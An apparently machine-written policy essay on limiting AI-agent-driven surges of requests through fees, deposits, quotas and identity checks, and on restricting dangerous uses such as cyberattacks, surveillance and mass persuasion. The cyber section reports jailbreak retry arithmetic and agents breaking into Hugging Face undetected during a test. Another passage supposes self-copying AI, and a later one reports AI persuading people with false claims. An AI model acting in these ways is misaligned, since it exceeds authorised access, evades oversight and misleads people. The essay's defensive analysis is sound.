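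| What happens when one succeeds | Someone gets what they had a right to | One applicant gets what another would have got | Someone gets what they had no right to |

The overall success rate can mislead. Suppose a benefits office used to approve 600 of 1,000 claims a month and now approves 780 of 1,600. Its approval rate has dropped from 60% to 49%, and staff may well complain about getting more bad claims. But each month 180 more people get money they are entitled to. If each claim costs £40 to process, the 600 extra claims cost the office about £133 for each additional person it pays, which is good value unless the benefit is very small.

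Approval rates also change when tired staff approve or refuse claims too quickly. To account for this, the office could draw 200 claims at random from before the surge and 200 from during it, remove the dates, and have experienced assessors examine them all thoroughly. It should also check the facts in each claim, because a model can make a false claim read as well as an honest one.

A single surge can contain all three kinds of request. The Brazilian claims presumably include some from people who are ill and used a chatbot to help describe their symptoms. If the benefits office confirms each certificate with the doctor who supposedly signed it, it can stop the forgeries without making the form harder for those people.

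## Restoring a cost with fees, quotas, identity checks and delay

An office that has weeded out forged certificates may still receive more honest requests than it can answer. It can respond by restoring some of the expense or effort that agents removed. Besides the familiar fees and quotas, there are at least seven other ways to do this, and each deters different people. For example, replacing a £20 fee with a three-hour appointment would deter people who are short of time instead of people who are short of money.

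| Instrument | Who gets through most easily | Burden on honest users | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per request | People with money | A good request costs as much as a bad one | Packing more into each request |
| Refundable deposit | People with a sound case and spare cash | Small, if the office judges well | One deposit for many requests |
| Penalty for baseless requests | People sure of their facts | Fear of punishment for a mistake | A new name, or another institution |
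| Quota per person | People with few requests | None below the limit | Friends' names or fake accounts |
| Length limit | People with simple cases | Hard on complicated cases | Splitting one request into several |
| Computational cost | People with fast computers | Long waits on an old phone | Renting or hijacking computers |
| Verified identity | People with the right documents | Loss of anonymity | Borrowing a real person's identity |
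| Waiting period | People who aren't in a hurry | Harm in urgent cases | Starting many requests at once |
| Appearance in person | People with free time who live nearby | Travel and lost wages | Paying others to attend |

Governments had added friction of some kind in 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. An office can introduce most of these measures within weeks, so they may become the standard response even where one that takes longer to introduce would work better.

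### What a fee does to the railway's claims

In the railway example, 10,000 passengers have claims worth between £0 and £100 to them, and agents cut the cost of filing from £60 to £5. Suppose each claim also costs the railway's claims office £20 to handle.

| Cost of filing | Claims | Claimants' gain, before any fee | Handling | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 of effort | 4,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 | £0 |
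| £5 of effort, no fee | 9,500 | £451,250 | £190,000 | £261,250 |
| £5 of effort, £20 fee | 7,500 | £431,250 | £150,000 | £281,250 |
| £5 of effort, £45 fee | 5,000 | £350,000 | £100,000 | £250,000 |

A £20 fee makes each passenger consider what the office spends on a claim before filing one. The 2,000 passengers who drop out had claims worth £15 on average, or £10 after the effort of filing. The office would have spent £20 on each of those claims, so the net saving is £10 per claim, or £20,000 in total.

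If the office can handle only 5,000 claims, the fee has to be £45. The net gain falls to £250,000, because the office turns away some claims worth more than they cost to handle.

A longer form could also reduce the number of claims to 5,000 by raising the effort of filing to £50, but the net gain would be only £25,000. The £225,000 difference equals what the 5,000 claimants would have paid in fees. Time spent on a form is lost, whereas someone can still spend a £45 fee. If the office spends it on staff, each fee covers handling that passenger's claim and one more, with £5 left over.

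### Why the sum misleads

The calculation measures a claim's worth by what the claimant would pay to make it, not by whether she deserves the money. Suppose the railway owes two passengers £60 each. One has savings and pays the £45 fee. The other has only £30 until Friday and can't pay, so the calculation treats her the same as someone who didn't think £60 was worth the trouble.

A lottery for the 5,000 places would treat the two passengers alike. If only the winners file, the net gain is £137,500, which is £112,500 less than with the fee, because small claims are as likely to be drawn as large ones. Accepting that loss to keep money out of the decision seems reasonable for refunds that passengers have a right to, but not for restaurant bookings.

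Waivers can protect poor people from a fee, but applicants have to prove that they are poor, which brings back the paperwork. Waivers also weaken the fee as a deterrent. In Cohen-Sasson's data, more than a third of the people suing without a lawyer in American federal courts had a waiver, so a higher court fee wouldn't deter them. Fees often aren't an option for welfare applications, because many jurisdictions forbid charging for them.

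Who keeps the fee also matters. A railway that charges £45 to claim a refund profits from the claims it receives and from the passengers who don't bother to claim, so it has less reason to run its trains. Any fee should go to someone other than the railway or be returned to passengers whose claims succeed.

Australia's proposed fees for freedom of information requests would cover little of the system's cost. A 2025 bill would charge for requests about anything other than the applicant's own personal information, and the government has cited a wave of AI-generated requests. IDM's *FOI System Costs Soar $A61 Million* reports an analysis by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the bill. At an estimated A$50 each, 9,587 requests would raise A$479,350 a year, or 0.6% of what the system costs. The average request costs about A$4,100 to handle, so the fee could save a substantial amount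 only by deterring requests. Some of the people deterred would be journalists, whose readers benefit from requests without paying towards them.

The institute's figures also suggest that volume wasn't the problem. Agencies decided 34,000 requests in 2016–17 and only 21,000 in 2023–24, but the time spent on each had risen from 13 hours in 2006–07 to 51. These figures wouldn't show a surge since mid-2024. Schmitz and colleagues list the fee among responses that appear effective, but they also say Australia has only considered it. If so, the fee hasn't yet deterred any requests.

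### Charging for bad requests

A fee costs the same whether a request is good or bad. A deposit that the office returns when a claim succeeds costs honest people less. If a claim pays *v*, the chance of success is *p*, the effort of filing is *c* and the deposit is *D*, a person files when

*p* × *v* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose an honest claim for £20 has a 95% chance of success and a bogus claim for £150 has a 20% chance. Filing either one takes £5 worth of effort. If claimants must also put down a £40 deposit, which they lose if the claim fails, the honest claimant expects to win £19 and lose £7 in effort and deposit, so she files. The cheat expects to win £30 and lose £37, so he doesn't. A nonrefundable £20 fee would instead deter the honest claimant but not the cheat, because filing would cost each of them £25.

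A deposit loses its advantage if the office can't tell good claims from bad ones, and some honest people don't have £40 to put down. An office that keeps the forfeited deposits also has a reason to refuse claims. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about protecting human reviewers from too many submissions, adds that a deposit must apply to each request separately. If one deposit covers a whole account, its owner can send 10,000 requests without paying more.

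A penalty works similarly but doesn't require money upfront. Its effect depends on the chance of getting caught. If an office catches one in 50 baseless requests, and each is worth £10 to the sender, the penalty has to exceed £500 to deter the sender. A penalty that large may also deter people with good claims who worry about making a mistake.

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, uses suspension instead of a fine. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist. So strict a standard protects honest authors, but anyone who deletes the false citations is safe, however poor the paper. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts support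 the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. Someone under suspension could also go to a rival site. Institutions could prevent this by sharing their records of offenders, but Naito objects that this would amount to a surveillance system.

An office can sometimes restrict the people who profit from bulk filing without restricting claimants. In the Netherlands, where companies object to property valuations on behalf of owners, a narrow reform stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain types of requests, but owners can still object to their valuations.

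### Quotas and the identities they need

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latest batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets, writes Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Volunteer moderators used to deal individually with the few authors who sent in far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has made it hard to say how much that is. Since 1 October 2026 each author may submit two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

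Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, thinks a quota suits arXiv because a relatively small share of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (The Insider, 2026). Rejected papers count towards the limit, since moderators have to read them too. A quota also means that an author with ten drafts has to choose two, and will probably send the best ones. A $50 fee wouldn't have that effect on a rich laboratory, which could pay for all ten, but it might stop a doctoral student in a poor country from sending her only paper.

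A joint paper counts only against the quota of the author who uploads it. This spares people with many collaborators, but it also lets five co-authors who take turns post ten papers a month. The US National Institutes of Health similarly decided in 2025 to accept at most six grant applications a year from any one lead investigator. A laboratory with several senior scientists could get round that limit by changing who is named as lead. Both quotas still make bulk submission harder, because the people who lend their names use up their own allowance.

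Quotas don't limit a surge of people who each send one request. None of the 10,000 railway passengers has more than one claim, so a limit of two a month wouldn't block any of their claims. The same is true of most people now suing without a lawyer in American federal courts.

A quota also fails if one person can open fifty accounts. CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out traffic lights, no longer reliably distinguish people from software. Schmitz and colleagues recommend official digital identity instead, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. A service can use it to enforce a limit per person automatically and to fill in details the state already holds, so that honest applicants have less to do than before. But an identity check excludes people without documents, and some people have good reason to stay anonymous. According to Caldron Pool's *Truth Tax*, a post on a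 partisan blog, the Greens senator David Shoebridge said that Australia's bill would stop whistleblowers from making information requests anonymously.

Japanese authorities used a cruder substitute during a consultation on the country's energy plan, when they blocked submissions from certain network addresses. Because an address identifies a connection rather than a person, blocking one can silence thousands of people who share it at an office or university. Someone determined to send more comments can still switch to a mobile phone or route them through another country. Schmitz and colleagues say the responses to such surges appear effective, but their survey wasn't designed to measure effects. A block like this may be justified for a few hours during an attack, but as a permanent rule it would exclude too many people who had done nothing wrong.

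### Length, and what people do when one feature has a price

A quota of one letter per person doesn't help an official who receives a letter of 4,000 pages. Naito expresses an office's total load as

*W* = *V* × *L*,

where *V* is the number of submissions and *L* is the time it takes to review each one. A limit on *V* alone gives people a reason to put more into each submission, which raises *L*.

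Patent offices have long charged more for larger applications. A patent application contains numbered "claims", each stating something the inventor wants to protect. Until April 2008, the European Patent Office charged €45 for each claim after the tenth. It then began charging €200 for each claim after the fifteenth, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The fee for 24 claims rose from €630 to €1,800, while applicants with 16 or fewer claims paid the same or less.

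Applicants responded, and *Patent Quality and Examination in Europe* (2016) reports that the number of claims in granted patents started to fall in 2008. The claims sections also became shorter, although independent claims, which don't refer back to other claims, became longer and presumably more specific. Naito cites later research that found applicants kept the same breadth of protection with fewer claims. If so, the examiners' work fell by less than the number of claims did.

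The Mondaq briefing predicted that applicants with 24 or more claims might find it cheaper to file two applications. The office failed to stem "divisional" filings, which split off part of an earlier application, but the 2016 paper attributes these mainly to the value applicants place on delay, so they weren't necessarily a way round the fee. A reader of the patent blog IPKat (2007) suggested moving some of the claims into the description instead. The office partly closed off that route in April 2009, when it began charging €12 for every page after the thirty-fifth (European Patent Office, 2009).

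The US patent office charges for claims beyond twenty, but its charge for long documents doesn't affect most applications. *The Expanding Patent Document* (Crouch, 2026) covers 7.6 million applications published between 2005 and early 2025. Over that period the average number of claims fell, while specifications grew from about 7,600 words to over 13,000. Crouch blames the fee schedule, which is a good explanation of why claims stopped multiplying. But specifications had been growing since the early 1980s, so the fees probably failed to stop that growth rather than causing it.

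Naito proposes combining several features in one score. For each feature, such as pages, claims or references, the office divides the submission's count by the usual count and raises any result below 1 to 1. It then multiplies the results together. A submission with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 8, and only submissions above some threshold face an extra cost. Someone who cuts pages by adding claims gains little. Nobody has checked such a score against the time reviewers take. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed figures, the whole scheme usually does no better than hiring and training reviewers if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, and Naito concedes that they might need only one or two.

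Some stock exchanges charge traders extra if they place thousands of orders for every trade they complete. Those who trade heavily but cancel little are exempt. A restaurant could similarly charge diners who cancel nine out of ten bookings. These charges work well when wasteful users can be identified by their abandoned requests, but a trader may be able to improve his ratio of orders to trades by making a few tiny trades.

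Hard limits may also face legal challenges. In 2007 the American patent office adopted a rule that let applicants make up to 25 claims without meeting extra requirements. Opponents sued, and the office withdrew the rule in 2009.

### Computing power, waiting and turning up

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by making senders solve a computational puzzle for each message. One computer would need 116 days to solve ten million one-second puzzles, but a spammer with 1,000 hijacked machines would need less than three hours. Naito cites a 2004 rebuttal, which found that a puzzle easy enough for ordinary senders takes negligible effort for an attacker with more computing power.

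Puzzles are even less suited to valuable requests. If an hour on a rented processor costs 5p, a puzzle would have to run for 900 hours, or more than five weeks, to deter as many railway passengers as a £45 fee. It would waste electricity, just as filling in a form wastes an evening, and passengers with old phones would wait longest.

A waiting period can give people time to think, but it does almost nothing to limit the volume of requests from agents. A person may give up after a day of checking for a reply, while an agent can have 10,000 requests waiting at once without its owner having to monitor them.

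Waiting limits volume only if it uses up a person's time. Naito describes a scheme in which someone shows an identity document, waits in an office and shows the document again before leaving with a code for one submission. The wait grows in proportion to the submission's multiple of the threshold, so if the base were, say, two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would require 16 hours. Naito doesn't recommend the scheme as it stands, but uses it to show that an office can slow bulk senders without judging content, taking up reviewers' time or letting senders get through with money alone.

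Richer companies still have an advantage, because they can hire people to wait. By Naito's arithmetic, if a submission is worth 10,000, hiring someone to wait costs 30 an hour and the submission is at twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it. Requiring people to turn up in person therefore stops those who send thousands of requests worth very little each, but it doesn't stop a fraud worth a lot.

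Naito argues that requiring people to spend time is fairer than charging them money because everybody has the same number of hours. But a cleaner who takes a morning off may lose her pay, while a salaried manager loses nothing, and the trip is hardest for people who are ill or live far away. If 5,000 railway passengers each waited three hours, they would spend 15,000 hours without benefiting the railway. A visit makes more sense when it establishes something, such as whether a person's face matches their passport.

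### Handling more requests instead

Most of these problems disappear if the institution can answer everybody. The railway knows which trains it cancelled and may know who held tickets. If it could pay all 10,000 passengers automatically, at a processing cost of £2 each, nobody would need to file a claim. By the same method of counting, the net gain would be £480,000, more than with any fee in the table. An office that can't pay automatically can replace free text with a structured form, which software can check in seconds and which can't hold a 4,000-page submission.

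Governments have barely started on this. They made only small redesigns in 13 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. South Korea, for instance, introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. In 21 cases they brought in AI tools, usually for a single step such as analysing public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. Larger reforms need several agencies to cooperate and often a change in the law, and can take years or even decades, which is too long for an office in the middle of a surge.

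Agents might make the decisions faster, but laws often restrict automated decisions by government. An office may also come to depend on one supplier. If an official remains responsible for each decision, somebody has to check the agent's work, which limits the time saved.

Budgets can limit what claimants receive even when processing claims costs nothing. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past. If agents helped everyone to claim, the department would need more money for benefits. A government that couldn't find it might cut payments or narrow who qualifies, so claimants could lose money even if no form or fee stopped them from applying.

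Naito's strongest objection is that capacity can't keep up with growth. If an office starts at half its capacity and its load grows by 30% a year, it will be full after 2.6 years. Doubling its staff at that point gives it only another 2.6 years. A limit that reduces the growth rate delays overload much longer than another round of hiring does.

The argument that hiring is futile is convincing for papers and patents, where one person with an agent can produce almost any number. It is much less convincing for refunds and benefits. The railway can never receive more than 10,000 valid claims from 10,000 passengers, so the problem ends once it can handle that many. Recipients should therefore check whether demand has a natural limit before they rule out hiring.

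### A rule for choosing

An institution can try the following measures in order, starting with the one that burdens honest people least. It may need more than one, because a surge can have several causes.

1. If it already has the facts, it should pay or decide without waiting for a request.
2. If many requests are false, it should check the facts people are lying about. Where it can judge reliably, it can add a deposit or a penalty, with an exemption for people who can't afford a deposit.
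3. If a few senders cause most of the strain, it should give each verified person a free allowance that covers ordinary use, and charge or refuse requests beyond it.
4. If requests have become longer, it should use a structured form. If it has to charge for size, it should price all the features that take up time and watch for new ones.
5. If many people each send one sound request, it should add capacity. Until that arrives, it should take urgent cases first and draw lots among the rest, because a fee would make people pay for something they have a right to.
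6. If requests compete for a fixed number of places, or mainly serve the sender, it can charge a fee. The handling cost is a sensible starting point, and the fee should go higher only if the queue keeps growing.

Temporary limits tend to outlast the emergency, so each one needs an end date and a record of who stops applying. The record matters most for fees and required visits, because a shorter queue looks like success even if the people who stopped applying had the best claims.

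The railway can start by paying ticket holders automatically. Passengers who bought a paper ticket with cash will still have to claim, but a short form with a photograph of the ticket should be enough. If a claims company then sends 5,000 forms, the railway can require a £40 deposit on each and return it for every valid claim.

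## Uses to keep rare or to close to agents

There are two reasons to keep a use of agents rare or leave it to people. The first is that a single wrong action may do damage that nobody can repair, such as an outbreak of disease, which no deposit could pay for. The second is that the expense of doing the work without agents may have protected ordinary people from governments, companies and campaigns that can afford almost any fee. A £40 deposit deters a company from filing bogus refund claims because the company stands to lose about as much as it hopes to gain, but a national police force would barely notice a £40 charge for tracking somebody.

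The reason for restricting a use affects which limit to choose. When a single action could be disastrous, the most important limits are on who may take it and who checks it beforehand. Few people object when detectives follow one suspected kidnapper. Surveillance does harm when the police can follow everyone, so limiting the total amount of surveillance does more good.

### When nobody can repair the damage

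The uses that could do irreparable damage include releasing weapons, attacking computer systems, making dangerous pathogens, running power and water networks, and letting AI systems copy or improve themselves without supervision. These uses aren't equally bad. Engineers can usually restore a power supply within days, though some patients who depend on machines at home may die before then. Nobody can recall a virus once it has started to spread, and an AI system that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers may be almost as hard to recall.

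The earlier verdict on synthetic DNA was that agents should not be allowed to order it. Suppose laboratories place a million orders a year, and an agent would save £10 of staff time on each, or £10 million in total. If an outbreak would cost £1 trillion, the saving isn't worth the risk once agents add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an outbreak. Nobody can measure a chance that small by running trials. But an agent can still compare prices and prepare the order for a named scientist to check and place, which keeps much of the saving.

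Someone must also be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills people. Mitchell and colleagues point out that weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control raise questions of accountability and moral responsibility beyond those raised by purely digital agents.

Presidents Biden and Xi have at least agreed on a principle for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 they affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use them. This was a political statement with no provision for inspections, and it covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that precede it. If an agent had merged the reports from separate warning systems into one summary during the false alarm of 1980, people would still have made the decision, but they might have had no separate reports to compare.

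### What each kind of limit needs

| Limit | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Someone to vet users and watch their accounts | A thief can use a vetted person's account |
| Licence | A test, and inspectors who can withdraw the licence | Competent people can have bad intentions |
| Two-person approval | Two people who check separately and have time to do it | The second person may simply trust the first |
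| Cap on deployments | A reliable count of running copies | Software is easy to copy |
| Exclusion | A point that every such action must pass through | Honest users lose the benefit too |

Restricted access means giving a capability only to named or vetted users, and each new user weakens the restriction. Suppose every vetted account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is about 5%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. That risk may be acceptable for a tool whose developer can shut off a stolen account within an hour, but not for instructions on making a pathogen, which a thief needs to read only once.

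A public authority issues a licence under published conditions, usually with a right of appeal, whereas a company can refuse access without giving a reason. However, a regulator may need two years to write the rules and hire inspectors, and by then the tool will be several generations old. Licences therefore suit activities that change slowly, such as running a laboratory or a waterworks.

Two-person approval requires two people to approve a request. If each would wrongly approve one dangerous request in 20, and they judge independently, both will approve only one in 400. If the second person approves whatever the first approved, both will still approve one in 20. Much the same happens if both rely on one agent's summary, so each needs to see the original evidence.

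A cap on deployments limits how many copies of an agent can fail together. A water company with 40 treatment works could let agents control two of them, so that a shared mistake would affect 5% of the works. Boddy and Joseph compare their proposed ceilings on agency to limits on nuclear material. But agents are harder to count than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with a copy of an agent can make another in minutes. The water company would do better to count the connections between agents and its pumps than the copies, since connections are much harder to duplicate.

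Excluding agents from a use altogether requires someone who can stop the action. A manufacturer can stop a DNA order and a crew can stop a launch order, but an attack on a computer system can start from any laptop. A rule against using agents for such attacks would mostly restrain people who obey rules, so AI developers have tried to control who gets access to the agents.

### Giving cyber tools to defenders first

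When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

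Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an assessment led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI itself rated Astra and has mixed incentives, since a high rating advertises the model's power but also delays its release.

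OpenAI gave different customers different versions of GPT-6 Astra. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, an access route for defensive work.

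OpenAI had already tried this approach with weaker models. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a programme that began in February with a $10 million grant fund. By April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, and offering more powerful functions to those who passed stricter checks. Anthropic, a rival developer, has also limited the release of its Mythos models, which have advanced cyber capabilities.

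The argument for giving defenders the tool first is that they have more to do than attackers. An attacker may need only one flaw, while the owner of a program has to find the flaws, repair them, test the repairs and get people to install them. Suppose a new tool can find 300 flaws in a widely used program, and its owner can repair ten a week. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, attackers can choose from all 300. A six-month head start would let the owner repair about 260 of them first, leaving 40.

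Repairing 260 of the 300 flaws still leaves 40 for an attacker who needs only one. But Astra's successful attacks on a browser and an operating system combined several flaws. If an attack needs two, the same repairs remove more than 98% of the possible pairs. The lead therefore helps most with well-protected systems, where one flaw isn't enough to get in.

Everyone else gets a version of Astra that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about three times in five. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to look for abuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts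 that seem risky.

These safeguards also burden honest users. OpenAI expects them to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wants, and warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security. Vetting users also doesn't stop an agent from attacking systems on its own. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

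### Who picks the defenders, and how long their lead lasts

In the programme that OpenAI expanded in April, individuals verified their identity online, companies applied through an OpenAI representative, and researchers who wanted the fewest restrictions needed an invitation. A large bank can meet these requirements easily, but they may be much harder for a volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of hospitals use, because she has no employer to vouch for her.

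Developers also sell to some applicants and compete with others, which is a reason not to let them choose alone. An outside panel could rank applicants by how many people depend on the software they maintain, and hear appeals from those it rejects. A government agency may both protect its own country's networks and break into those of other countries, so it could use the tool to find a flaw and keep it secret for a future attack. Access should therefore come with a duty to report flaws to whoever can repair them.

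Defenders probably have a short lead over attackers. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and rated Astra Critical only seven months later. If OpenAI's rivals improve as quickly, defenders may have only months before attackers get something similar, or less if someone releases a capable model that anyone can download and modify.

With a three-month lead, the owner in the example could repair only 130 of the 300 flaws. A repair also doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it, and publishing one can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. So the first defenders to get access should include those whose software updates automatically, because their repairs reach users fastest.

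Giving defenders a short lead is still better than giving them none. But the number of people with access is a poor measure of whether the policy is working. Developers should find out how many fixes users have installed, and delay the general release if users have installed few and no rival has released anything similar.

### What it used to cost to follow someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered whether police had conducted a search by attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracking it for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Five of them thought that monitoring someone for so long invaded his privacy whether or not the police had touched his car. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of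 privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so the police did it only in unusually important cases.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how large this practical protection had been. The title refers to Alito's joke that in the eighteenth century a very tiny constable would have had to hide in the suspect's coach. They put an FBI agent's pay at $50 an hour and assumed that secretly following a car takes five cars with one agent in each. For GPS tracking, they counted a $40 monthly fee and four hours' pay for fitting and removing the device.

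| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, in secret | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, in secret | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Radio beeper, followed by car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
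| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over 28 days, secretly following someone with five cars costs 770 times as much as tracking them by GPS. Using a beeper is only about 60% cheaper than using the five cars, because two people still have to follow its signal by car.

Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Police could still use it, but would normally need a warrant. The rule fits earlier decisions, including the Supreme Court's ruling that police could follow a beeper on public roads. Although the rule seems to punish police for being efficient, Bankston and Soltani say they welcome greater efficiency. They think a radical increase in police power needs new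 legal limits to prevent abuse.

They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Comparing each technique with the previous generation is a more serious weakness. Three improvements that each cut the cost to a fifth would together reduce it to less than 1% of the original, and none of them would trigger the rule. Courts could avoid this by always comparing with the same starting point, such as the cost of five cars.

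Their figures also leave out the cost of reading the results, where agents make the most difference. Suppose an analyst needs five hours to work out from a month of locations where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Her pay is $250, slightly more than the GPS tracking costs. If an agent can do the same work for $1, the cost of analyzing 10,000 people's locations falls from $2.5 million to $10,000.

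Surveillance data is already plentiful. Flock Safety, an American company, scans 20 billion vehicles a month and alerts police officers within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*.

Cheap tracking can also prevent crime, and Wheeler argues in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* that cameras can do so at a reasonable cost. He distinguishes an alert when a stolen car passes a camera from a search of the records of where a car has been. It is sensible to restrict the searches more than the alerts, because an alert about a stolen car reveals little about anyone else, while a search of old records can expose months of a person's life. Wheeler expects American courts to require warrants for such data eventually, though he quotes a court that answered "not today" when it considered the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

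The Cato Institute (2026) responds to Lehman, a writer who favours cameras everywhere, by imagining a camera aimed at his house. It would deter burglars, but officials could also see what parcels he receives and when his children leave for school.

Warrants control individual searches but don't limit their number. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) propose limiting how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A force that could look up the movements of only 500 people a year would have to save its searches for serious cases, much as it did when following someone took five cars. The limit should count people instead of queries, since a single query to an agent can cover everyone who drove past a mosque. The force would also need a reserve in case a child goes missing after it has used up its 500.

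### Enforcing every minor rule

Agents could also enforce rules that officials have mostly had to ignore. Suppose a driver overstays her parking ticket by a few minutes 100 times a year, and a warden catches her once and fines her £60, an average of 60p per offence. If an agent checked every space through a camera, she would pay £6,000 a year. The council presumably set the fine at £60 because it expected wardens to miss most offences. To keep the average penalty the same, it would have to cut the fine to 60p.

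Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues made a general case for "inefficiently automated law enforcement" in 2015. They see inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement of laws whose drafters assumed officials would show some leniency.

But rare enforcement can be unfair too. An officer who can stop only one speeding driver in 1,000 has to choose which one, and may choose by race or by the state of the car. A camera that records everyone gives him less room to do that. Also, some rules, such as limits on what a factory may put into a river, were presumably meant for everyone to follow all the time.

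A council that wants an agent to enforce a rule should first decide what penalty it would set if it expected to catch everyone. It should also have a person hear appeals, because the agent may not know that a driver overstayed a parking limit to help someone who had collapsed.

### Persuasion by the million

Changing someone's mind in conversation used to take another person's time. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, to test whether AI does this better than people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI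 about a non-political topic.

The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and had good reason to try hard because they could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
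|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from 37.

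Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims a group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

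When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants had also chosen to take part in a paid study, and many voters won't spend 14 minutes with a stranger.

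Even a small effect could matter if a campaign reaches enough people shortly before a vote. A million 14-minute conversations would take human persuaders about 233,000 hours, which would cost £2.8 million at £12 an hour, the basic rate for ordinary persuaders in the study. If an AI conversation costs 10p, the same campaign would cost £100,000.

A speed limit like the one in the study would remove the AI's advantage in each conversation, but a slow agent can still hold a million conversations at once. A quota would limit how many conversations a campaign's agents start. It shouldn't apply when someone asks a chatbot for the case for a wealth tax, since she has chosen to hear it. Labels are unlikely to be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that telling people AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive.

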